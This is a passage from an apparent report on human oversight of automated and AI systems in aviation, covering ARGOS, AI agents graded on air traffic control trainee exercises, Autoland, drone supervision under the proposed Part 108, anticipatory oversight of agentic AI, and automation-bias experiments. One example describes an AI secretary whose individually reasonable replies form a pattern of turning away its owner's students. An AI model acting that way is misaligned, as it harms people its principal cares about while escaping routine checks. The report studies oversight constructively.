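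*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, lists what she would need instead. The relevant information has to reach her in time, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and a workable way to do so.

The traffic manager has the authority and usually the time, since the nine aircraft are still at their gates. Interpreting the plan is harder. She could compare the storm forecast with one from another source, and check the assumed number of arrivals against what she knows about the runways. If the software shows which inputs mattered most, she can concentrate on those. If it can recalculate the plan, she can ask what would happen if the storm came an hour late. Without these features, she can only judge whether the plan looks reasonable.

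That sort of judgement is good for catching absurd plans, such as one that sends thirty arrivals an hour to a closed runway, but much worse for catching a plausible plan that uses one wrong number. If the staffing data list five controllers on a shift when one has gone home ill, the plan may send too many flights to a sector that nobody is free to split. A local supervisor would know about the missing controller, which is a good reason to let local facilities refuse suggestions.

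But a facility that turns down a delay may only move the congestion to its neighbours, and its managers may not see that effect. The national plan might be better even if every local manager disliked their own part of it. A reviewer therefore needs to know what her refusal would do elsewhere, as well as what is wrong with the recommendation.

A bad plan is less dangerous than a bad clearance because controllers still separate the aircraft. If too many arrive, controllers can put some in holding patterns or refuse to accept more from the next sector. The main risk is that controllers get more work than they can safely handle. A manager can also abandon the plan later if the storm changes course, provided someone is still checking the plan.

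The FAA could learn more by comparing SMART's forecasts with what happened than by asking reviewers to inspect each plan more closely. If the software repeatedly predicts too much capacity on windy afternoons, a few months of records would show this, but a single recommendation would not. The records should include the suggestions that managers turned down, because otherwise nobody could tell whether turning them down had helped.

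### ARGOS and the simple flights at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL is developing a system called ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System) at its Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. According to its *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system would show controllers the conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones. Under certain conditions, such as night traffic, ARGOS would also carry out solutions itself, which would make it limited-action automation.

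In his slides *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Peter Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, compares two ways to increase automation. Path A automates more and more functions for all traffic. At some point, the software makes most decisions and the controllers mainly monitor it. Path B fully automates a small set of simple situations early on and then extends the set. Maastricht chose Path B to avoid that monitoring stage.

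de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, make a similar case. A controller who supervises automation of every flight may lose her skills and her grasp of the traffic. If the software takes some flights completely and she keeps the rest, she goes on practising. It is also clearer who is controlling each aircraft.

According to the slides, ARGOS must find solutions that keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart at present, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. The margin presumably grows because predictions get less certain further ahead. Within those limits, the software tries to send each aircraft directly to the point where it leaves the sector, to let it climb as soon as possible and to delay its descent. Solutions should also be stable, so that a pilot doesn't get a new instruction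 every time the software recalculates.

ARGOS would send its clearances by data link and then check how the aircraft responds. For a climb, it would compare the altitude in the clearance with the one the pilots have selected, which the aircraft transmits. For a change of route, it would compare the clearance with the planned path in the aircraft's computer. Maastricht began exchanging such data automatically with onboard computers in 2022 (CANSO, *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world's most advanced controller-pilot communication system*, 2022). These checks could reveal a wrongly set altitude before the aircraft reaches it, which a spoken readback can't always do, but they can't reveal that the clearance itself was a mistake.

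Hendrickx divides traffic into basic and complex scenarios but does not specify when ARGOS would hand a flight back to the controller. It might do so if the pilot refuses the clearance, the aircraft's data does not match the clearance, or a storm turns a basic scenario into a complex one. How well a handover works will depend on how much the controller already knows about the flight and how busy she is.

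Workload is the harder problem, because a controller may be unable to take over all the automated flights if the system fails. Hendrickx expects automation to bring controllers "less stress but more traffic". Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 flights, and ARGOS lets her sector take 25 by controlling 15 of them itself. She normally has a comfortable ten flights, but if ARGOS fails she has all 25, including 15 she hasn't been following. The centre would need to keep total traffic low enough for people to take over, or have a backup that can keep the automated flights safe while supervisors bring in more staff. It is sensible to start with night traffic because there are fewer aircraft to take back.

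According to a legal study for ARGOS, claims after an accident would probably shift from operators towards organisations and producers, and from negligence to defectiveness. A court that might now ask whether the controller took reasonable care would be more likely to ask whether the software was defective if ARGOS had been in control. This seems fairer to a controller who never handled the flight, but it doesn't settle who should act if she notices an aircraft controlled by ARGOS approaching one of hers. She would need clear authority to intervene, and probably some duty to do so, or she and ARGOS could each wait for the other to act.

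*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, January 2026) described ARGOS, then still a prototype, as the closest any system had come to automating a controller's decisions. The paper added that ARGOS relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than the latest AI methods. The system does use machine learning for supporting predictions, such as how fast an aircraft will climb.

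### Which advice controllers accept

In an experiment published in 2014, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own way of working. Sixteen professional controllers first solved a series of conflicts in a simulator. Later they saw the same conflicts, disguised so they wouldn't recognise them, along with advice that supposedly came from automation. The advice was really either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but workable one.

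The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. But they still rejected some of their own solutions. A controller may solve the same problem differently on another day, or may judge a solution more harshly when she thinks a machine produced it. So a rejection isn't good evidence that the advice was bad.

A controller will accept software that imitates her, but its advice adds little when she would have done the same thing anyway, and it may repeat her mistakes. Advice that departs from her habits could show her something she has missed, but she is more likely to reject it. Matching her style may be most useful when a tool is new and she is still learning what it can do.

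De Rooij's experiments with Maastricht controllers examined a different kind of advice, about which flights to delegate to automation. In the first experiment, the controllers could give the software any flights they liked, and they mostly ignored the simulator's suggestions. Most also rejected a scheme in which the software controlled one sector and they controlled another. They preferred to divide flights by how much each would interact with other traffic.

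De Rooij tested whether controllers agree on which flights are complicated by adding a single flight to snapshots of real traffic and asking them to rate its complexity. Their ratings differed in the middle of the scale, but they reliably identified the simplest and the most complicated flights. A centre could therefore probably use one rule for all controllers to decide whether automation should handle flights at either extreme. Controllers are more likely to dispute whether it should handle the flights in between.

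In a final, more realistic experiment, controllers preferred a scheme that allocated flights based on interactions between them to a simpler one based on traffic flows. The preferred scheme was also slightly more efficient. The experiment also showed that when automation and a controller share a sector, an automated flight can conflict with one the controller is handling, and somebody has to decide which of them moves. De Rooij concluded that to make these mixed conflicts less common, the software needs to be able to give the same instructions as a controller and work from the same agreements with neighbouring sectors.

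These experiments measured what controllers accepted and preferred in a simulator. Controllers who ignored suggestions from an unfamiliar program might follow them readily after a year of good advice, which would expose them to the opposite risk, automation bias.

### AI agents on the trainees' exam

Carvell and colleagues tested software against the standard human trainees must meet. They adapted the five-month basic course at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. Trainees control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises set in an invented sector called Medway, and instructors grade their work.

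The researchers rebuilt the exercises in a computer model of British airspace and tested two programs. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust each aircraft's planned path. Each program controlled three half-hour exam exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then judged whether each of four skills was satisfactory. In the table, "coordination" means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

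| Program and test date | Skills judged good enough | Skills judged not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, planning, controlling |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning, controlling | Safety |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every skill, so neither program passed. On safety, Hawk's assessor recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation, although the assessors found no case in which aircraft came too close. Trainees learn to give clearances that will keep aircraft apart even without further instructions. If one aircraft has to climb through another's altitude, the controller should first make sure that their paths are far enough apart, or stop the climb at a safe altitude. Predicting that the aircraft will be clear in time isn't enough, because the pilot may respond slowly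 or the wind may change.

The grading was reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by software. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were about as consistent on the software as on the trainees. The human grading also gave Hawk's developers usable feedback. After the first round, an assessor commented that Hawk had short-term plans but did not always consider the bigger picture, so the developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier.

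Hawk's improvement may be partly due to that coaching, since it seems to have faced the same three exercises both times. The test was also easier than the trainees' exam in some respects. The programs sent instructions directly to the simulator rather than by radio, and the researchers left out human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. Neither program is a learned model, so their grades are weak evidence of how newer AI systems would do. A trainee who passes the basic course still needs further training to get a licence.

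Another program from the same research effort is meant to address the failure to ensure separation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, which simulates every proposed clearance before issuing it. The simulation varies the wind and the pilots' response times. It also checks what would happen if communication failed and the aircraft followed their last clearances for 15 minutes. If a proposed solution creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to solve that conflict too, or goes back and tries another solution.

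Mallard keeps the number of choices manageable by putting aircraft on fixed parallel lanes. Its designers also restricted it to methods that controllers recognise, such as moving two aircraft onto separate lanes. The program links each instruction to the manoeuvre it belongs to and the condition that triggered it, so a controller could find out why it was issued. The evidence so far is preliminary and comes from discussions with controllers and tests in simplified traffic. Simulating first deals well with the uncertainties the designers included, but the program can still be wrong about events they left out.

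### Oversight beyond the controller

A single controller can't do all the checking these systems need, and Gaube and colleagues divide it among three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and can lead to changes in the software, the training or the way people work. Compliance oversight checks whether the organisation follows its rules and legal duties.

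In one example, a controller sees a predicted conflict and a recommended solution, which she may accept, modify or replace with her own. She can ask a pilot or her supervisor for more information. If the software seems unreliable, she or the supervisor can disable it and return to manual procedures. The supervisor watches several sectors and may notice that controllers in three of them are rejecting the same kind of recommendation.

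At the systemic layer, experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers study the recorded recommendations and how controllers responded to them. They might find that the software misjudges climbs in hot weather and have it corrected. Compliance staff can demand evidence, order changes or suspend the system. Gaube and colleagues want these staff to be separate from the people who run operations. Beyer's request for independently verified tests of SMART belongs mostly at this layer, because a traffic manager reviewing one plan can't provide such tests.

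Dividing the work can make it unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible for oversight, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight may then fail. A controller might assume that engineers would have withdrawn a faulty tool, while the engineers assume that controllers would have reported it. A centre can reduce this risk by naming who may switch the tool off during a shift, who must investigate afterwards, and who decides whether to switch it on again.

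Gaube and colleagues also say that situations in which oversight is infeasible are "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, partly because many centres have basic backup systems. That seems too optimistic. On the night of the Überlingen collision, Zurich's lone controller had too much to do to oversee all his traffic, and his managers could have changed the night staffing long before.

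## Automatic landing, single-pilot flight and drone fleets

The controller at Zurich had too much to do, but he was awake and at his desk. Pilots sometimes faint or run short of oxygen and cannot use an override, so engineers have built systems that take over the aircraft. Some manufacturers also want to leave one airline pilot alone in the cockpit for hours at a time, and the FAA proposes to let one person oversee several drones that mostly fly themselves.

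### How Autoland works

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, introduced Autoland in 2019 for small aircraft that often fly with a single pilot. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a dedicated button to make the system land the aircraft. Autoland can also start by itself. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, Garmin says this happens when the system recognises that the pilot can no longer fly. The system has to infer this from signs such as the pilot not responding to its prompts.

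The system then picks an airport based on distance, fuel, weather, wind, runway length and the terrain on the way. It transmits an emergency code and announces its destination by radio in a synthetic voice. It can't process spoken replies, so controllers cannot give it a clearance and can only keep other aircraft out of its way. It descends, lowers the wheels and flaps, lands using satellite navigation, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

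The pilot in command normally decides where to land. With Autoland, engineers made most of that decision years earlier, when they chose how the system ranks airports, and nobody on board has to approve the result. A pilot who recovers can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel, or the autopilot key on the panel, once. A frightened passenger could press the same button and leave nobody flying, so the screens show an instruction for passengers to keep their hands and feet off the controls.

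### The King Air in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The operator said, according to FLYING magazine, that Autoland activated by itself when the cabin air became too thin. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed at 2:19 p.m. Garmin told King Air Magazine that this was the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in a real emergency.

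The automated radio messages suggested that the pilot was incapacitated. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). But both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* explains that they deliberately let the system keep control. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the cabin pressure had failed, and were ready to take over if Autoland went wrong. It later thanked them for their "exceptional judgment", according to AIN (2025).

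The two pilots were healthy, but they had a good reason to sit and watch. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement before people notice anything wrong, so a pilot who has just lost cabin pressure has good reason to doubt his feeling that he is fine. Their choice also meant that controllers had to clear a path for an aircraft they believed nobody aboard could fly, and they couldn't ask it to wait or turn.

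The crew had final discretion because they could have disconnected the system at any moment, and they exercised it by leaving the system on. As with the controller's countdown, a log would look the same if both pilots had been unconscious. Only their own account afterwards showed that they had decided to let the system land. A button marked "continue" would fix this for conscious crews by recording their decision, as long as the system still landed when nobody pressed it.

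### The F-16's last-second recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter takes over for a few seconds, whereas Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn as blood drains from their heads, or can focus on a target and fly into a hillside. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has attributed 26% of the aircraft's losses and 75% of its pilots' deaths to flying into the ground. Earlier systems gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't act on.

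The automatic system continually calculates the escape path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at about five times gravity. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes control only when the path is about to touch the ground, flies the escape, and then gives control back to the pilot.

The system waits so long to intervene because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. If it intervened early, it would spoil attack runs and pilots would switch it off. The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, the second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and the third was to prevent collisions. They used flight tests to look for the point by which even an aggressive pilot would have begun to pull up, and set the system to act after that point.

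Pilots can override the recovery in case it is triggered by mistake, for example by an error in the map. They are not expected to judge every recovery in the second or so available. Usually, a mistaken pull-up frightens the pilot and ruins the manoeuvre, whereas a missed one destroys the aircraft and kills the pilot. Letting the system act before the pilot does is therefore much easier to justify here than it was with MCAS, whose mistakes pushed the nose towards the ground.

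The US Air Force began fielding the system in 2014. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at more than eight times gravity. His aircraft dived past the speed of sound while his instructor shouted at him to recover, and the system pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count is partly guesswork, because a few of those pilots might have pulled up in time, but the system acts so late that there can't be many.

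None of this takes much away from the pilot's final discretion, because the pilot can't exercise it when unconscious and otherwise regains control of the aircraft within seconds.

### One pilot in the cruise

On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay in the cockpit while another rests, as on Air France 447. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, an airline could carry only two. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but in cruise they would take turns resting, leaving one to fly alone. Single-pilot operations, a more distant prospect, would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight. US airline rules require at least two pilots.

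Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault have pressed for allowing a single pilot in cruise. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific to certify the A350 for this, and Dassault designed its Falcon 10X business jet with it in mind. They argue that cruise is the quietest part of a flight, that the autopilot already flies the plane, and that a pilot who has slept properly will land better than one who has spent ten hours watching screens. Airlines would also need fewer pilots.

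The European regulator, EASA, commissioned a study from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The researchers reviewed earlier work, listed the hazards of leaving one pilot alone at the controls, looked for measures that might offset each hazard, and tested scenarios with airline pilots in flight simulators. They reported in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. The pilot on duty might fall ill or doze off with nobody to notice. A pilot woken in an emergency is groggy for some minutes. A visit to the toilet leaves the controls unattended, and a lone pilot has no colleague to catch a wrong altitude or a misread message.

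The new arrangement had to be proven safe, and the study covered only existing cockpits. Its conclusion therefore doesn't establish that flying with one pilot is unsafe, and a manufacturer could try again with a new cockpit. EASA is now examining whether smarter cockpits can help two-pilot crews.

A Lufthansa flight in February 2024 illustrates the researchers' concern. The copilot of an Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. For about ten minutes the aircraft flew on autopilot with 205 people on board and nobody in charge. The captain's normal door code brought no response, so he used the emergency code, and the copilot regained consciousness in time to open the door. The captain diverted to Madrid. The autopilot was sufficient only because nothing else went wrong. An unreliable airspeed reading in those ten minutes would have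 disconnected it with no conscious pilot in the cockpit.

Air France 447 is a difficult case for both sides of the single-pilot debate. Two pilots were in their seats and still lost the aircraft. But one of them noticed the climb, and a lone pilot would not have had that help. The resting captain returned only after the aircraft had stalled, and a colleague who has to wake up first is even less likely to arrive in time.

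Pilot unions reject the whole idea. ALPA (2025), the largest union of airline pilots in North America, supported an effort in the US Senate to halt such plans, and its president said there was "no safety rationale for removing pilots from the flight deck". Its members' jobs are at stake, as are the manufacturers' sales, so the study is better evidence than either side's statements, and for now it supports the unions.

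The captain would keep legal command while asleep, as now, but only one pilot would be awake to act on that authority. The practical ability to overrule the automation would then depend on that pilot's health, and no alarm yet detects incapacitation quickly and reliably.

### From a pilot to a company

Small drones in the US fly under FAA rules called Part 107. Each flight has a certificated remote pilot in command, who must normally keep the drone in sight. Flying it out of sight requires an FAA waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight for deliveries, crop spraying, surveying and other work, generally below 400 feet.

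Part 108 is not yet law. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the FAA sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. What follows describes the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

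The proposal has no pilot in command. For the larger, certificated operators, the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions instead. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, but a coordinator would need five hours' experience on the particular model within the past year, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2025).

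DroneXL quotes the FAA's explanation that the supervisor is "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the unmanned aircraft. Section 91.3 uses almost the same words for the pilot in command. But unlike a captain, who is aboard the only flight they command, a supervisor might have a hundred drones in the air and be watching none of them. In practice, the supervisor has authority over the operation and decides which routes to fly, in what weather and with which staff. Somebody else has to notice if a particular drone is about to turn towards a crane.

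The flight coordinator would have limited powers. The proposal rules out sticks, pedals and joysticks. Coordinators could use buttons or touchscreens to give simple commands, such as a new heading, altitude or speed, which the drone's computers would carry out. DroneXL reads the text as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. On that reading, the FAA could accept a design that flies with no person watching.

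The FAA reasons that nobody is on board to take charge and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe. It therefore proposes "to shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", as some countries do in their laws on self-driving vehicles. A company can train staff, pay damages and lose its permit, but it depends on software that others wrote. The standards body ASTM has therefore explored whether operators and manufacturers should share accountability as aircraft become more autonomous.

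Many drone operators objected. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments, reported that industry groups argued the ban on manual control would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing businesses that rely on skilled pilots. A coalition of drone groups proposed a separate path for low-risk flights, described in DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025). Each flight would have a certificated remote pilot in command with at least ten hours on the model, and each pilot would fly only one aircraft at a time unless the FAA waived the limit. The proposal would largely keep the FAA's scheme for fully autonomous flights.

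The objection is strong for a person inspecting a bridge from half a mile away, who can see the drone and has flown it for years. It is weaker for a delivery drone ten miles away, because the coordinator sees through a camera over a radio link, perhaps with a delay. If the link fails, neither a joystick nor a touchscreen can control the drone. The FAA could allow manual control for flights like the bridge inspection without requiring it for long-distance deliveries.

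Pilots of crewed aircraft have a different complaint, about who must give way. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to Part 108 drones in many places away from airports and crowded areas. A glider pilot would then have to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see. AOPA wants the FAA to make drones detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026.

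### How many drones can one person watch?

The proposal sets no specific limit on how many aircraft one coordinator may supervise. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary, that a coordinator must not have more aircraft than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. According to DroneXL, the manufacturer would determine whether one coordinator may supervise several aircraft, and the FAA would judge each company's plan for multiple drones case by case. Fleet caps, such as 100 aircraft for a package delivery company with a permit, apply to the company as a whole and not to each coordinator.

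The words "and emergency" make a big difference. Suppose a coordinator watches 20 drones, each of which needs help once every five flight hours, and each problem takes three minutes. She gets four calls an hour, which take 12 minutes in total, but there is about a one in six chance that another drone will need her while she is dealing with the first. If a thunderstorm makes all 20 need her at once and she takes them in turn, the last one waits 57 minutes, which is longer than many delivery drones can stay in the air.

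The number of drones one coordinator can oversee depends less on her skill than on what the drones do while they wait for her. One person can reasonably oversee many if each drone can land safely by itself or return home, but 20 is far too many if they need her to find a landing place, whatever her average workload. A regulator should therefore ask about the worst case, in which a single cause such as bad weather, a lost radio network or a faulty software update affects the whole fleet.

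Companies could also pool their staff. A white paper from NASA (2025) discusses "m:N operations", in which several people share a larger number of aircraft, and suggests that an operation should be able to give a single aircraft its own remote pilot when necessary. This works for one drone in trouble, provided somebody is free to fly it and can quickly learn what it has been doing. In the thunderstorm, there would be too few pilots for each drone in trouble to have its own.

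According to the FAA's fact sheet, companies must record each flight's time, path and purpose, and the names of the staff assigned to it. After an accident, investigators could find out within minutes who was watching the drone. But if she was also watching 19 others, knowing her name would not help them much in judging whether she could have prevented the accident. The record would also need to include how many drones she was watching and which of them were signaling for help.

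### Does setting the limits count as deciding?

If nobody can review each action as it happens, perhaps the human decision is the earlier one that set the limits. Baum and Laux count this as a way of being on the loop. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea for AI agents, which carry out long series of small actions by themselves. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Its owner can't approve each reply without doing the work herself. If she only checks the totals, she may find out too late that it has been turning away her students. Each refusal was reasonable because the students had asked at short notice, but she would never have accepted the pattern.

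They propose that she write down beforehand what she wants and why, in what they call a normative agenda. The table applies the agenda's four parts to a drone company, with examples added for this report.

| Part of the agenda | What it settles | Example for delivery drones |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Deliver within 30 minutes, but never at the expense of people's safety |
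| Authorisation boundaries | What the system may and may not do | No flights in winds above 25 knots |
| Considerations | Values to apply where the rules run out | Don't send every flight over the same street |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand the decision to a person | Sensors disagree, or the landing place is blocked |

The agenda has to affect what the system does. Baum and colleagues borrow a test from the philosophy of "meaningful human control", which says that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. If the supervisor lowers the wind limit to 20 knots, the drones should stay on the ground in a 22-knot wind. Afterwards she inspects what the drones did and revises the agenda, and the cycle repeats.

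On this view she exercises oversight, because she causes the system's behavior and can change it. She is also answerable for the results because she had the chance to take precautions. This means she owes the people affected an explanation, even if she is not to blame. Baum and colleagues also distinguish the ways an agenda can fail. She may never have thought about gusts (specification), the software may have measured the average wind instead (translation), a drone may have taken off regardless (compliance), or nobody may have read the logs (inspection). The type of failure helps show where to look for the person responsible.

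The strongest objection is that she decided about a kind of situation, as she imagined it, and not about the flight that went wrong. Boeing's engineers chose the limit on MCAS, a human decision that people should answer for. But nobody at Boeing decided to push the nose of Ethiopian 302 down, and nobody there could have stopped it. If choosing the limit counts as "the human decision", any machine with a designer is under human control, and passengers can no longer tell from that phrase whether a person could save them. Baum and colleagues list the danger of an illusion of control among the objections to their account.

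They also list moral luck. Two supervisors may set the same wind limit for the same good reasons, but if a gust blows one supervisor's drone into a playground and injures a child, only that supervisor has to answer to the parents. This seems less damaging, because captains and surgeons already live with luck of that kind.

The best reply to the main objection is that advance limits are meant to work alongside live intervention. An escalation trigger brings a person back when the system meets something it can't handle. But that person has to be awake, free and quick enough, which is the problem that led to advance limits. The trigger must also fire in situations its author did not foresee. A trigger such as "ask for help if the sensors disagree" can do this because it doesn't depend on predicting the cause, but others catch only the failures someone has listed in advance.

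Setting limits counts as a human decision about policy. It can make a named person answerable for how a fleet behaves, but it gives no one final discretion over a particular flight unless someone also has the means and time to step in. Losing that discretion is acceptable for some decisions. TCAS works better because its engineers settled the manoeuvres beforehand, and the F-16 system saves pilots who could not have made any decision.

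Limits set in advance also deserve more trust when the people who set them can learn quickly from mistakes. A company that makes a thousand deliveries a day can discover a badly chosen wind limit within weeks, mostly from near misses. Garmin waited six years for Autoland's first complete emergency landing, so its engineers have to find most of their mistakes in tests, where they choose the emergencies themselves.

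## Experiments on whether people catch automation errors

Alarms and override buttons help only if people respond correctly. When no alarm sounds, somebody has to notice the problem unprompted. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people do both, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers who think people are unreliable automate every task they know how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, with some from the cockpit.

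Skills fade without use, so a veteran operator who has spent years watching automation may handle the controls like a beginner. He usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. The copilots of Air France 447 had less than a minute to get it before they lost control.

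Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

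If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can't check its reasoning as it works. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, like the traffic manager reviewing a plan from SMART. Bainbridge also said that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get little practice at work.

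### Failures in a simulator

Bainbridge's paper was an argument, and the experiments on cockpit automation came later. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 volunteers in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout four half-hour sessions for some volunteers and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

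After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with steady automation had become much worse at catching its failures. They caught roughly a third, while the volunteers with changeable automation caught roughly four-fifths. But in a second experiment, in which monitoring was the only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently with either kind. They could evidently see the failures when they looked, but got used to looking elsewhere when they had other work to do.

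That habit is partly sensible, since watching a reliable gauge takes attention away from steering. But even the more reliable routine missed about one malfunction in eight, which would be a very poor record for a certified autopilot. Pilots presumably check automation even less often when they have rarely or never seen it fail.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied automation that prompts people when something needs attention. A person who relies on it can miss a problem because no prompt appeared (an omission error) or follow a wrong prompt despite evidence against it (a commission error).

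In an experiment published in 1999, 80 students did a simulated flying task using gauges that the researchers told them were always right. Some students also had an automated aid, which was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

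In a 1998 simulator study, 25 airline pilots also did badly, missing about 55% of the automation's silent failures, such as a new altitude that didn't load properly. Every pilot who received a false engine fire message shut down the engine, even though the other engine indications stayed normal. Most later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

Shutting down a healthy engine is usually safer than ignoring a real fire, so the pilots' caution made some sense. Their false memories are more worrying, because they would have honestly described evidence that didn't exist to an investigator who interviewed them.

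### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The group was somewhat rusty in the simulator but could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well.

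The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight management computer usually handles. Without the computer and its map, only one completed the arrival, approach and climb away from the runway without a significant navigation error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

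The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, and secretly disabled the alerts that would have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | What happened | Pilots who diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 69% | 75% strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

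Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but many then responded poorly. When the altimeter was faulty, most disregarded correct guidance from the flight director and followed the altimeter. The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

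About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. The pilots whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors and got more stall warnings. This fits the idea that skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation does, but a single test of 16 pilots can't establish the cause. Casner and colleagues also had no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown without automation.

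### Newer studies of AI advice

These experiments are between 12 and 33 years old, and the automation in them was much simpler than today's AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools and that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Some recent figures look much lower than the students' 65%. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560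 assessments (about 7%).

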